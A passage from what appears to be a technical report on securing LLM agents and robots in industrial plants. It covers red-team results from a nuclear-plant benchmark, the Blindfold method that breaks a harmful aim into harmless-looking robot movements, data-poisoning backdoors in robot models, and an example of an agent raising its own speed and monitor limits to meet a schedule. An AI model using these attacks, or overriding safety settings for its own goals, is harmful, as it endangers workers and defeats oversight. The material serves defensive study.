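A session lasted up to ten turns. After each message, the attacker learned whether a safeguard had blocked it, which agents had reacted, how many alarms were active and whether the plant had become less safe. This let the attacker start with a harmless question and build up to a dangerous request, although almost all successful attacks took three turns or fewer.

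Fixed rules set the authority level required for each action based on its type, the equipment involved and the state of the plant. For example, a major adjustment to a safety system needed level 3 authority in normal operation and level 4 in an emergency. Bypassing a safety system was always forbidden. The rules ignored the wording of the request, so an attacker could not pass off a major action as routine. Minor actions took effect at once. Higher-impact actions needed approval from a mock console, a program that stood in for a human approver.

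An attack succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions, such as the ability to remove heat from the reactor core. The simulator determined this from the plant's state, so Lee and colleagues didn't need another language model to judge whether a reply sounded harmful.

### How often the plant lost a safety function

For their main comparison, Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four fairly small models that are well behind the strongest ones of December 2026.

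| Model in all five roles | Sessions in which the plant lost a safety function |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 (8.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 (11.4%) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 (11.4%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 (12.1%) |

The differences are too small to rank the models. The rates are also probably lower than a live attacker would achieve, because recorded messages are not adapted to the new team's replies. When the attack software wrote fresh messages for two of the models, GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 23.7 per cent of sessions, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the best result in the replay, lost one in 37.5 per cent. The recorded sessions were a filtered selection, which may account for part of the gap between the replay and live results.

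Claims of authority were the most effective type of fresh attack, succeeding in 37.8 per cent of sessions with GPT-5.4 mini and 54.2 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5. Urgent requests succeeded in 18.9 and 34.5 per cent of sessions, respectively. Posing specifically as the plant manager to obtain a high-level action succeeded in 24.2 and 50.0 per cent.

### Defences that depend on the model

Lee and colleagues also switched two defences on and off: the safety advisor and a set of ten extra safeguards. The safeguards included signature checks on incoming messages, a two-person rule for major actions and a requirement to cite a procedure. The table shows the loss rates for fresh attacks, with about 72 sessions per model in each row.

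| Plant at the start | Extra safeguards | Safety advisor | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | No | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Normal | No | Yes | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Normal | Yes | No | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Normal | Yes | Yes | 1.4% | 43.1% |
| Small coolant leak | No | No | 23.6% | 40.8% |
| Small coolant leak | No | Yes | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Small coolant leak | Yes | No | 29.2% | 44.4% |
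| Small coolant leak | Yes | Yes | 29.2% | 33.3% |

In normal operation with the extra safeguards on, adding the advisor cut the number of sessions GPT-5.4 mini lost from 15 to one, but raised the number Claude Haiku 4.5 lost from 24 to 31. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The increase could be, since its 95 per cent interval runs from about 6 points lower to 26 points higher. A real effect is more plausible given the logs, in which the advisor running on Claude Haiku 4.5 approved many false claims of authority that the GPT-5.4 mini advisor rejected.

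The advisor's value also depended on the state of the plant. During the coolant leak, without the extra safeguards, adding the advisor raised GPT-5.4 mini's loss rate from 23.6 to 40.3 per cent. A plant therefore has to test such a defence with the model it will use and under the emergency conditions it expects.

### Do different models fail on different attacks?

At least one of the four models failed on 50 of the 149 recorded sessions, but no session caused all four to fail. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' failures hardly overlap, meaning that each model has its own weaknesses.

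Chance alone would produce almost the same result. If four models each failed independently in 10 per cent of sessions, at least one would fail in

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 per cent

of them, and all four in 0.1⁴, or one session in 10,000. The observed share with at least one failure was 33.6 per cent.

The published counts imply the number of sessions in which two or three models failed, which allows a more exact comparison. The last column below uses each model's actual failure rate and assumes that the models fail independently.

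| Models that failed | Sessions observed | Sessions expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 93.8 |
| One | 37 | 46.0 |
| Two | 11 | 8.4 |
| Three | 2 | 0.7 |
| Four | 0 | 0.02 |

There were 65 failures in total, and two or more models failed in the same session 13 times. If the failures were independent, about nine such sessions would be expected, a difference small enough to be chance.

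Each model also faced each recorded attack only once. A language model can respond differently to the same messages, so replaying the attacks four times against a single model might have produced a similar table. Repeated runs would separate a model's lasting weaknesses from chance. One result suggests real differences between the models. Gemma 4 lost a safety function in 7 of 18 attempts to suppress a pressure-system alarm, compared with 1, 2 and 4 for the other models, but this is the most extreme of many small comparisons and could be due to chance.

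### How errors spread through a team

False claims can spread through messages between agents as well as through shared memory, and may become more convincing as they spread. If a maintenance agent accepts the false vendor's notice and passes it on, the tank's agent receives it as a finding from a fellow agent.

In NRT-Bench, attackers who used a compromised auxiliary agent to target a high-level action succeeded in 28.1 per cent of fresh sessions with GPT-5.4 mini and 47.5 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5. One compromised agent can therefore mislead the rest of a team. These rates do not show how many agents a false claim had to convince before an attack succeeded.

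Evidence on these threats is scarce. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that attacked AI agents. Most focused on prompts, memory and tools in single agents, with less attention to attacks that involve people or complex teams of agents.

Using the same model throughout a team helps errors spread, because an argument that persuades the operator may also persuade the advisor. If an attack fools each of two agents 10 per cent of the time, it will fool both 1 per cent of the time when the agents are independent, but 10 per cent of the time when they have exactly the same weakness.

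This is a reason to mix models, but the benefit depends on how the team makes decisions. Lee and colleagues suggest a panel that acts only when all four models agree, and estimate that it would have prevented all 50 losses. Such a panel would work well if the models failed independently, even if their failures sometimes overlapped. But if each agent can act alone, an attacker has to fool only one of them. If four models each fail about 10 per cent of the time, the loss rate could then approach 34 per cent.

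Nobody has shown that the panel would work, because every team in the test used a single model. The losses were recorded for whole teams, so they don't show how each model would vote on a particular action. A panel would also block useful actions. If each of four models independently and wrongly refused 5 per cent of useful actions, the panel would refuse about 19 per cent. During a coolant leak, operators are supposed to authorise the injection of more coolant, so a refusal could itself deprive the plant of a safety function.

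### What a mock console leaves out

The mock console in NRT-Bench approves actions by following a set of rules. Human approvers can get tired or come to trust the agents after a good year, but they can also telephone the manager or notice that a vendor is writing from an unfamiliar address. The benchmark's loss rates could therefore be too high or too low for a plant with human approvers. The same limit applies to the results for attacks that tried to manipulate the console's approval, which succeeded in 37.5 per cent of fresh sessions with GPT-5.4 mini and 49.2 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5.

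The console also cannot show what happens when an impostor convinces the agents and the agents then convince an operator. Lee and colleagues tested the first step without people, and Li and colleagues tested the second with office workers' tasks. An experiment that combined both steps would need trained crews.

A useful next step would be to replay the recorded attacks in a control-room simulator, with operators in place of the mock console. Suitable facilities exist; in 2012 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, sponsored a project to buy a low-cost simulator for measuring how people perform in control rooms. *NuHF Claw* (2026), which describes an AI agent that estimates how likely nuclear control-room operators are to make an error, also leaves long trials with active crews to future research.

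### Approval designs with evidence behind them

The strongest results come from software that can block an action without human approval. Hossain and colleagues also used their monitor to block actions directly, including those it had too little evidence to assess. For one agent, this cut the share of cases with a harmful effect from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent, with little disruption to legitimate work. The monitor detected 89.2 per cent of violations, so an approver who relied on it would still have missed some.

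Rules set in advance help when they decide the outcome without asking a person. A third group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action before the agent started. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8 per cent of its excessive actions, so they blocked fewer of them than the people who had reviewed every action. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 of the excessive actions they covered. At the tank, a fixed cap of 77 °C is a "never" rule, whereas a rule to ask the operator above 77 °C would leave the batch dependent on the operator's attention.

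Training can help, but its effect may be narrow. Half of Bahner and colleagues' students practised with an aid that twice failed to report a fault. When the aid first failed in the later test, 18 per cent of these students missed the fault, compared with 80 per cent of those who had only been told that failures were possible. The practice did not make students less likely to follow the aid's false diagnosis. Operators at the tank would need practice with wrong advice as well as missing alarms.

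*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting mistakes in an AI system's output to see whether people catch them. This could keep operators alert after training and would let a plant measure how often its own operators approve bad requests. The plant would need to ensure that planted mistakes could never reach the equipment.

Warnings have had more mixed results. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because the warnings made the agent seem open about its limits. Warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and made the agent's claim easy to check. For the tank, a prompt could show the requested setpoint next to the recipe temperature and the reading from the safety trip's own thermometer.

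Other designs are still based mainly on reasoning. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for approval of a whole plan, or ask only before the agent goes beyond set limits. An operator could approve the day's heating plan in the morning, and the agent would ask again only before departing from it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether someone can undo them.

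The approval prompt for a change to the tank's setpoint could state how long the operator has to reverse the change before the product spoils. The software could restore the old setpoint before that deadline unless the operator confirms the change again.

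## Robots that share a workspace with people

A worker beside the robot arm may have less than a second to get out of its way, while an operator who approves a bad setpoint at the tank has several minutes to reverse it. Approval prompts therefore cannot protect the worker. The protection has to act automatically, whatever command the agent has sent the arm.

### From a sentence to a movement

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot directed by a language model into a planner, a translator, the hardware and a feedback loop. If the operator at the tank types "load the next drum", the model plans to find the drum, grip it, lift it and set it on the pallet. The translator turns each step into a call with coordinates, and the robot's controller works out how to move the joints. Cameras then show the result, and the model revises its plan if the drum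 has slipped.

A vision-language-action model combines the planner and the translator. It takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the arm's next movements. Developers train it on demonstrations, often recorded while people steer an arm by remote control. Such a model can still work when a drum is in an unusual place, but it may produce no written plan for anyone to check before the arm moves.

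Reading a robot's plan reveals little about whether it is physically dangerous. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that an action can match the instruction perfectly and still be unsafe, because language leaves out force, friction and timing. For example, a robot told to "set the drum on the pallet" could follow the instruction exactly and injure a worker whose hand is on the pallet.

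Limits on speed, force and distance therefore have to be enforced below the model. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, call the layer of sensors and actuators the last line of defence against physical harm. In a typical cell, a laser scanner monitors the floor around the arm, and a safety controller slows or stops the arm when someone comes near. Neither device needs information about the model's goals to work.

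*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* gives a simple rule for slowing down. The 2026 paper uses an inner boundary *d*₀, where the robot stops, and an outer boundary *d*₁, beyond which it may move at its normal speed. Between them, the permitted speed rises in a straight line:

*v* = *v*ₙ (*d* − *d*₀)/(*d*₁ − *d*₀)

where *d* is the distance to the nearest person and *v*ₙ the normal speed. With boundaries at 1.1 and 2.1 metres and a normal speed of 0.5 m/s, a worker 1.6 metres away would slow the arm to 0.25 m/s.

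### The protective separation distance

The stopping boundary has to be far enough out that the robot comes to rest before a person can reach it. Engineers calculate the minimum as

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*

where

- *v*ₕ is the speed at which the person approaches;
- *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person;
- *T*ᵣ is the reaction time, from detecting the person to starting to brake;
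- *T*ₛ is the stopping time, from the start of braking to standstill;
- *B* is the distance the robot travels while braking;
- *C* is the intrusion distance, or how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it; and
- *Z* allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The person keeps walking while the system reacts and while the robot brakes, so *v*ₕ applies to both times. The robot moves at full speed only during the reaction time, and *B* covers its movement while braking.

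This formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of the main robot standard, ISO 10218-2, moved the calculation into a binding annex. The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because safety depends on the whole installation as well as the arm.

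The table uses illustrative values for the tank's arm. The person walks at 1.6 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and *C* and *Z* total 0.3 metres. The slow arm stops in 0.3 seconds and the fast one in 0.5. In the last column, a heavier load doubles the slow arm's stopping time.

| Part of the distance | Arm at 0.5 m/s | Arm at 1.5 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s, heavier load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 0.64 m | 0.96 m | 1.12 m |
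| Robot's movement before braking | 0.05 m | 0.15 m | 0.05 m |
| Braking distance | 0.08 m | 0.40 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 1.07 m | 1.81 m | 1.62 m |

Most of the distance comes from the person's movement, so it depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. The 1.6 m/s figure comes from another standard, ISO 13855, which sets it for a walking person. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes only 0.8 m/s for people working near a small UR5 arm, because the workspace is small. If the arm brakes at a constant rate, the paper's values give a distance of about 0.35 metres, compared with about 0.53 metres at 1.6 m/s.

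The safe distance between a person and a robot is less certain when the robot is a humanoid. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. The robot may also walk towards the person. The study therefore gives a worst-case distance based on measured stopping times and does not present it as certified.

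### Settings the agent should not control

Suppose engineers set the boundary of the tank's scanner at 1.07 metres, for an arm moving at 0.5 m/s. The agent is behind schedule and raises the arm's speed to 1.5 m/s. A worker then walks across the boundary towards the arm. Before the arm can stop, the worker could cover 0.96 metres and the arm 0.55, a total of 1.51 metres. They would collide after about 0.4 seconds, with the arm still moving at roughly 0.65 m/s if it brakes evenly.

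A separate speed monitor would prevent this by stopping the arm as soon as it exceeded 0.5 m/s. But if the agent can also raise the monitor's limit, it can remove the protection in two permitted steps. It could do so without an attacker's involvement, because a higher limit would help it finish the drums on time.

Payload settings are less obviously dangerous. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) notes that engineers often base the worst-case distance on the robot's maximum speed and load. If an agent understates the load, the arm's speed looks correct, but the arm takes longer to stop than expected. In the table's last column, the heavier load adds 0.55 metres to the distance the worker needs.

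Payload also matters when the arm is allowed to touch people. Power and force limiting, the main alternative to separation monitoring, lets contact happen but caps its force. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that this, too, becomes a limit on speed. If the energy of the impact compresses the body like a spring, the limit is

*v* = *F*/√(*μk*), with 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ

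where *F* is the highest permitted force, *k* the stiffness of the body part, and *m*ᵣ and *m*ₕ the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Suppose *m*ₕ is 40 kg and the robot's effective mass is 10 kg, but the agent's payload setting implies 5 kg. The calculated speed limit would be 34 per cent too high, and so would the force on the worker.

The 2025 standards address part of this problem. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition requires an assessment of cyber threats, protection of safety settings against unauthorised changes, and checksums. A checksum is a number calculated from the settings that can be used to detect whether anyone has altered them. Except on small, slow and weak robots, safety functions generally have to meet performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Nobody could show that a language model meets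 that limit.

However, a checksum does not show whether a change was sensible. An agent that holds the password for the safety settings could make an authorised change and generate a valid new checksum. The agent should therefore be unable to change these settings, as with the limits on setpoints. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes an external observer system that monitors separation, which makes it easier to keep the safety settings outside the agent's control.

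An agent can still help improve the settings. The software in the separation-zone study tracks where people walk and proposes a new safety configuration, comparing its cost, cycle time and use of space with the old one. At the tank, an agent could make similar proposals for a qualified engineer to check and enter. It could also slow the arm at any time, because a lower speed shortens the required distance.

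### Harmless steps with a harmful result

In 2024, Robey and colleagues used an attack called RoboPAIR to show that cleverly worded requests could make robots controlled by language models act unsafely. This is a jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to do something its training or rules should make it refuse. Later work has shifted to disguising the robot's movements instead of the request.

*Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Blindfold, an attack for someone who can speak or type to a robot but cannot see inside its software. The attacker first observes the room. A second language model, which the attacker controls, breaks the harmful aim into ordinary movements and surrounds the most suspicious one with harmless ones. Conventional software then checks that the robot can physically carry out each step. The robot's own model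 receives a list of movements, none of which looks dangerous on its own.

Most of the tests ran eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 187 harmful instructions in a household simulator. All eight are much weaker than the strongest models of December 2026. The table gives results for GPT-4o with an extra prompt to check requests for danger. The last column is the product of the two rates before it.

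| What the attacker sent | Got past the checks | Share of those carried out | Harm achieved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain request | 27.4% | 26.4% | 7% |
| Blindfold without the feasibility check | 88.4% | 41.9% | 37% |
| Blindfold without the cover movements | 59.8% | 80.1% | 48% |
| Full Blindfold | 93.2% | 77.6% | 72% |

The plain request often failed even after the model accepted it, because the model planned movements that the robot could not perform. The attack avoided this problem by doing much of the planning for the robot. The most effective of three further defences checked the model's output against formal safety rules, but 76.5 per cent of attacks still got past it.

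The researchers then tried 20 instructions on a real xArm 6, a six-axis arm controlled by GPT-4o. Eighteen got past the checks, and the arm carried out 12. With so few trials, the true rate of instructions carried out could be from about 36 to 81 per cent. A toy stood in for the person and water for a toxic liquid, but the model received descriptions of a person and a toxic liquid. The researchers supplied the objects' coordinates, so the arm did not have to find them by camera.

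The manufacturer's "safe mode" limited the arm's speed, acceleration and joint angles. It did not prevent the 12 harmful actions, because an arm can pinch someone while moving slowly and within its normal range. Huang, Yang and colleagues do not mention any certified function for keeping the arm away from people or limiting its force. A scanner might have stopped the arm before it reached a real person, but it would not have prevented other harms in the test set, such as damaging equipment or spying on documents.

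At the tank, an attacker might not need to communicate with the robot directly, because instructions hidden in a delivery order could supply the list of movements.

### Backdoors in the robot's model

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns during training and shows only when a particular trigger appears. An attacker can insert one by adding altered examples to a shared dataset or by publishing a model that already contains it. The model may then pass all of the factory's acceptance tests because the trigger is absent.

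*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor attack on two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. The model learned movements from camera images and did not use language. The researchers altered five demonstrations, a tenth of the total, so that the arm would drop a part when an everyday workshop object appeared at the edge of the camera's view. They ran ten trials in each condition.

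| Arm and task | Normal task succeeded, no trigger | Attack succeeded, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| FANUC, sorting screws | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FANUC, boxing parts | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| xArm 6, sorting screws | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm 6, boxing parts | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The altered movements stayed within the arms' limits on joints, speed and force, so the controllers would not have rejected them. The paper does not state whether certified safety functions were active, but they would probably have made little difference, since dropping a screw does not bring the arm closer to anyone.

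Retraining on clean examples barely helped, and the attack still worked in three or four of five trials. Software that removed suspicious background objects from the camera image worked better and hardly slowed the arm. The paper reports five completed tasks and one successful attack in the same five trials, which is possible only if the arm recovered after the attack and finished the task. A trigger on the part itself could evade this defence, because the software does not alter the parts in the image.

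Attackers may need fewer altered examples with a vision-language-action model. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), two poisoned demonstrations alongside 200 clean ones were enough to redirect a real six-axis arm. The attack was meant to make the arm ignore its instructions when an extra blue cup appeared and put that cup on a plate. With the cup present, the arm did this in 46 of 80 trials and failed its assigned task in 72. The 72 failures overstate the attack's effect, because the arm also failed 32 of 80 trials without the cup. The 46 redirected trials are stronger evidence, since the arm would be unlikely to put the cup on the plate by accident.

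An attacker can also choose how a robot fails. *TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a trigger in the instruction to cause specific failures, such as gripping an object a set distance off-centre. At the tank, workers might mistake a slightly off-centre grip for poor calibration until the arm drops a drum.

Testing for backdoors is difficult because the tester has to guess the trigger. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs a particular arm position, a visual cue and a word in the instruction at the same time. With all three, it worked in up to 70 per cent of trials on a sorting dataset, but any one or two had no effect. In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), the trigger was the robot's own history, and the attack began only after 20 steps, so a short acceptance test would have missed it.

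### When the backdoor has to produce a valid command

Many robots run on a language model that writes commands in a fixed format for other software to execute. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, planted backdoors in four small open-weight models by fine-tuning them on about 500 clean and 300 poisoned examples. The backdoors were meant to make the robot turn left regardless of the request. The trigger was an ordinary name for the robot, so an operator could have activated a backdoor by accident.

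The researchers first poisoned the stage at which the model describes the movement in words. The model wrote the wrong movement, but it usually returned to the user's original request when it produced the formatted command. When the poisoned examples contained formatted commands, the attack worked in about 83 per cent of trials on average. The models still correctly handled more than 93 per cent of requests that did not contain the trigger. These tests used a simple simulator and a small robot car, not an industrial arm, and the paper describes no certified safety function.

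A second language model that compared each command with the user's request cut the success rate to about 20 per cent, but increased the delay from less than one second to eight or nine. That delay may be acceptable for choosing the next drum, but a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 13 metres in eight seconds. Such a checker can screen tasks before the arm starts moving, but it cannot replace the scanner.

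### From one robot to the others

False claims can spread between robots as they do between software agents. If the tank's arm wrongly signals to a mobile robot that the aisle is clear, the mobile robot may set off without checking.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, tested attacks on teams of LLM-controlled robots that patrolled a warehouse, worked in a hospital with rules about cameras, or escorted hazardous cargo. The attacker could talk to only one robot in each team. The attacker first gained that robot's cooperation, then got it to pass on a supposed team protocol, and finally used the protocol to request forbidden actions.

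Of the 832 unsafe events recorded, the first robot directly triggered 320, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered the remaining 512, or 61.5 per cent. In 86 events, the influence had passed through at least five steps. Full compromise took between 3 and 12.2 rounds on average, depending on the model and the setting.

The paper's headline scores sound more dramatic than they are. "Obedience" reached 1.00 in one setting, meaning that the first robot carried out every request it had accepted; requests it did not accept are not counted. "Stealthiness" measures how small a share of all messages came from the attacker, so a team that exchanges many messages scores high even if any supervisor would notice the attack. "Infectiousness", which reached 0.90, gives extra weight to effects that spread through several robots, so it is not the proportion of robots affected.

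A robot's resistance to direct attacks was also a poor predictor of its team's resistance. GPT-5.1 scored perfectly on a separate test of direct harmful requests, yet its warehouse team had an infectiousness score of 0.62. The team attack was more elaborate than those requests, so the messages between robots may not explain the whole difference.

The paper's ethics statement confirms that all the experiments took place in simulation, although one figure caption refers to "real world" scenarios. The only safeguards were rules in the robots' prompts and limits on the format of their commands. The results therefore show what the robots decided to do, but not whether a scanner, speed monitor or force limit on each machine would have prevented injuries.

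To limit the spread, each robot should have its own safety layer that ignores messages from other robots. The tank's arm could then send the mobile robot a destination, but could not raise its speed limit or override its scanner. False information could still cause a loss, for example by sending the wrong drum to a customer.

### What the safety layer would leave open

None of these experiments is reported to have used a certified separation or force-limiting function, so nobody has measured how many of the attacks would have got past one. A fair test would repeat the xArm experiment with a working scanner and a moving dummy in place of the toy. Researchers could record how often the arm touched the dummy and with how much force, as well as how often the model accepted a harmful instruction.

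Even a perfect result would not cover everything the arm handles. If the tank's arm is carrying an open drum of product at 70 °C and a backdoor makes it let go, the splash could scald a worker even when the worker is outside the protective boundary and the arm is moving at its permitted speed. The cell would need a gripper that cannot open while carrying a load, or a lid on the drum.

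## How threat taxonomies are built

A threat taxonomy sorts threats into classes by stated criteria, but some threats fit more than one class. For example, suppose a contractor writes a false note saying that a tank's thermometer reads nine degrees high, and an AI agent misuses a tool as a result. This could be classed as hostile text, a false claim about a measurement, or tool misuse. Whoever builds the taxonomy has to choose one class or allow several. Security teams mostly use taxonomies as checklists, so they may never look for a threat that has no class.

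### What the designer has to decide

The designer of a taxonomy has to choose whether to classify attackers' actions, weaknesses, or kinds of harm. Raising an alarm limit is an action, while an allowed range of settings that includes some that would spoil the product is a weakness. Lists that mix these categories are hard to use because a single incident usually involves all three.

The designer also needs one or more axes, the criteria that separate the classes. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes two schemes with different axes. Wong and Saade sort risks by the part of the agent they affect: perception, reasoning, action or memory. ATFAA divides them into cognitive, temporal, operational, trust and governance risks. An engineer who wants to know which component to fix would probably find Wong and Saade's classes more useful.

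The classes in a threat taxonomy can come from a diagram of the system, a record of past attacks, a panel of experts or a review of the research. Each source has its own weakness. For example, a record of past attacks leaves out attacks that nobody has tried, while a diagram can produce threats that no attacker would pursue.

Taxonomies also differ in whether their classes can overlap. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) has five broad categories, including prompt injection and jailbreaks, tool abuse, and threats between agents. It allows them to overlap and classifies each attack by its main distinguishing property. Overlap is harmless in a checklist, but a plant that counts incidents by class might count the same incident more than once.

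### STRIDE

Engineers at Microsoft devised STRIDE in 1999, and its name is made up of the initials of six threat types.

| Threat type | Meaning | At the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone or something else | An impostor messages the agent as the shift manager |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | An intruder changes a setpoint on its way to the PLC |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | The contractor denies having written the note |
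| Information disclosure | Revealing something to the wrong person | A rival reads the recipe |
| Denial of service | Making something unavailable | A flood of traffic stops readings from reaching the agent |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | The contractor gets the setpoint changed through the agent |

The analyst starts with a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves through a system. It has four kinds of element, and only some threat types apply to each. Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, set out the standard rules:

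| Element | Example | Threat types that apply |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | A customer | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Process | The application that hosts the agent | All six |
| Data flow | A setpoint on its way to the PLC | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data store | The agent's memory | Tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service |

The analyst then asks how each applicable threat could occur at each element. This is thorough but slow. Nagaraja and colleagues' diagram of a robot system has five external entities, six processes, 26 data flows and three data stores, which makes

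5 × 2 + 6 × 6 + 26 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 136

questions. They instead used a variant called STRIDE-per-interaction, which concentrates on the data flows that cross a trust boundary, a point where data or authority passes between parties that are trusted differently. They chose it because their system is organised around two protected areas, and this variant draws attention to the points where security assumptions change.

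Analysts can use STRIDE to identify attacks that no one has carried out yet, which is useful for equipment as new as plant agents. But it was designed for computer security, and none of its six threat types is physical harm. It is also poorly suited to analyzing operators. An operator outside the system is classed as an external entity, so the analyst asks whether someone could impersonate the operator and whether the operator could deny having taken an action, but no rule prompts the analyst to ask whether a tired operator might approve 79 °C.

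### Catalogues of attacks

ATT&CK, produced by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, catalogues what attackers do. MITRE (2026) describes it as based on real-world observations. Its main classes, called tactics, are attackers' aims, such as getting into a network. Each tactic contains techniques, which are the ways to achieve that aim.

ATT&CK for ICS is the industrial version of MITRE's ATT&CK. According to WaterISAC's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK for ICS as Common Lexicon*, MITRE organised it around goals specific to industrial attackers, such as disrupting a process, destroying property and injuring or killing people. Two of its tactics have no counterpart in ordinary office networks: inhibiting response functions, for example by suppressing an alarm, and impairing process control, for example by sending false commands.

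The current edition, version 20, dates from 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month lists 12 tactics, 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques for ICS, along with 18 kinds of industrial equipment. It lists only 10 industrial campaigns, compared with 57 in the Enterprise version for ordinary IT. The industrial catalogue therefore draws on much less recorded attacker activity, so it is more likely to have gaps.

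The October edition of ATT&CK added campaigns against US water utilities and the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, apparently the one Dragos investigated. The new techniques that involve AI are in the Enterprise version, while the new ICS techniques cover how attackers run commands and communicate with compromised equipment. A team modeling an agent in a plant therefore needs at least the Enterprise and ICS versions.

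Names also change when a catalogue is updated. MITRE's April *Updates* (2026) introduced the first ICS sub-techniques and merged several older entries. "Unauthorized Command Message" and "Spoof Reporting Message" became two forms of a single technique, "Unauthorized Message". At the tank, a forged setpoint would be a command message and a forged temperature reading a reporting message. A plant that labelled its threats in 2025 would have to update the labels.

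ATLAS is MITRE's equivalent for attacks on AI systems. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* traces it to a 2020 project with Microsoft and other contributors, and lists the May 2026 release as current. EC-Council, a security training organisation, counts 16 tactics, 170 techniques and 57 case studies. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in autumn 2025. EC-Council's 170 probably includes sub-techniques, so the growth is smaller than it looks, though still rapid.

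Much of the material on agents came from outside MITRE. Zenity, which sells security products for agents, had its own matrix of attacks on AI agents, drawn from its research and other published work, and helped MITRE adapt the techniques for ATLAS. Zenity therefore has a commercial interest as well as expertise.

ATLAS is less strictly limited to real attacks than ATT&CK is. Since version 5, MITRE has graded the evidence for each technique, and "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. ATLAS can therefore list a threat before attackers use it, so a plant should check the grade before assuming that a technique is already in use. MITRE (2026) has begun turning parts of the catalogue into tests that defenders can run. Early scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

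### Lists from experts

OWASP, an open community of software security specialists, relies more on judgement. In December 2025, it released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications after more than a year of work, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies (OWASP, 2025). Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain that an earlier OWASP list already covered "excessive agency", but that they wanted to examine agents in more depth. A review board that included members from NIST and Cisco checked the new list.

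| OWASP class | A possible case at the tank |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | A sentence in a delivery order makes the agent aim for 79 °C |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent spoils a batch with its permitted write tool |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | An intruder uses the agent's login to the SCADA system |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An update to the MCP server contains a poisoned tool description |
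| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs a script from a false vendor notice |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | The agent saves the false note about the thermometer |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone alters a message from the maintenance agent |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One wrong estimate upsets heating, deliveries and maintenance |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A misled agent persuades the operator to approve 79 °C |
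| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent abandons its goal although nobody has attacked it |

The last two classes cover threats that STRIDE does not. felipepenha, a blogger who has summarised the list, includes "emergent unsafe behaviors" under rogue agents, so this class does not require an attacker. The classes overlap heavily. The delivery order hijacks the agent's goal and then leads it to misuse a tool, so it belongs under both ASI01 and ASI02.

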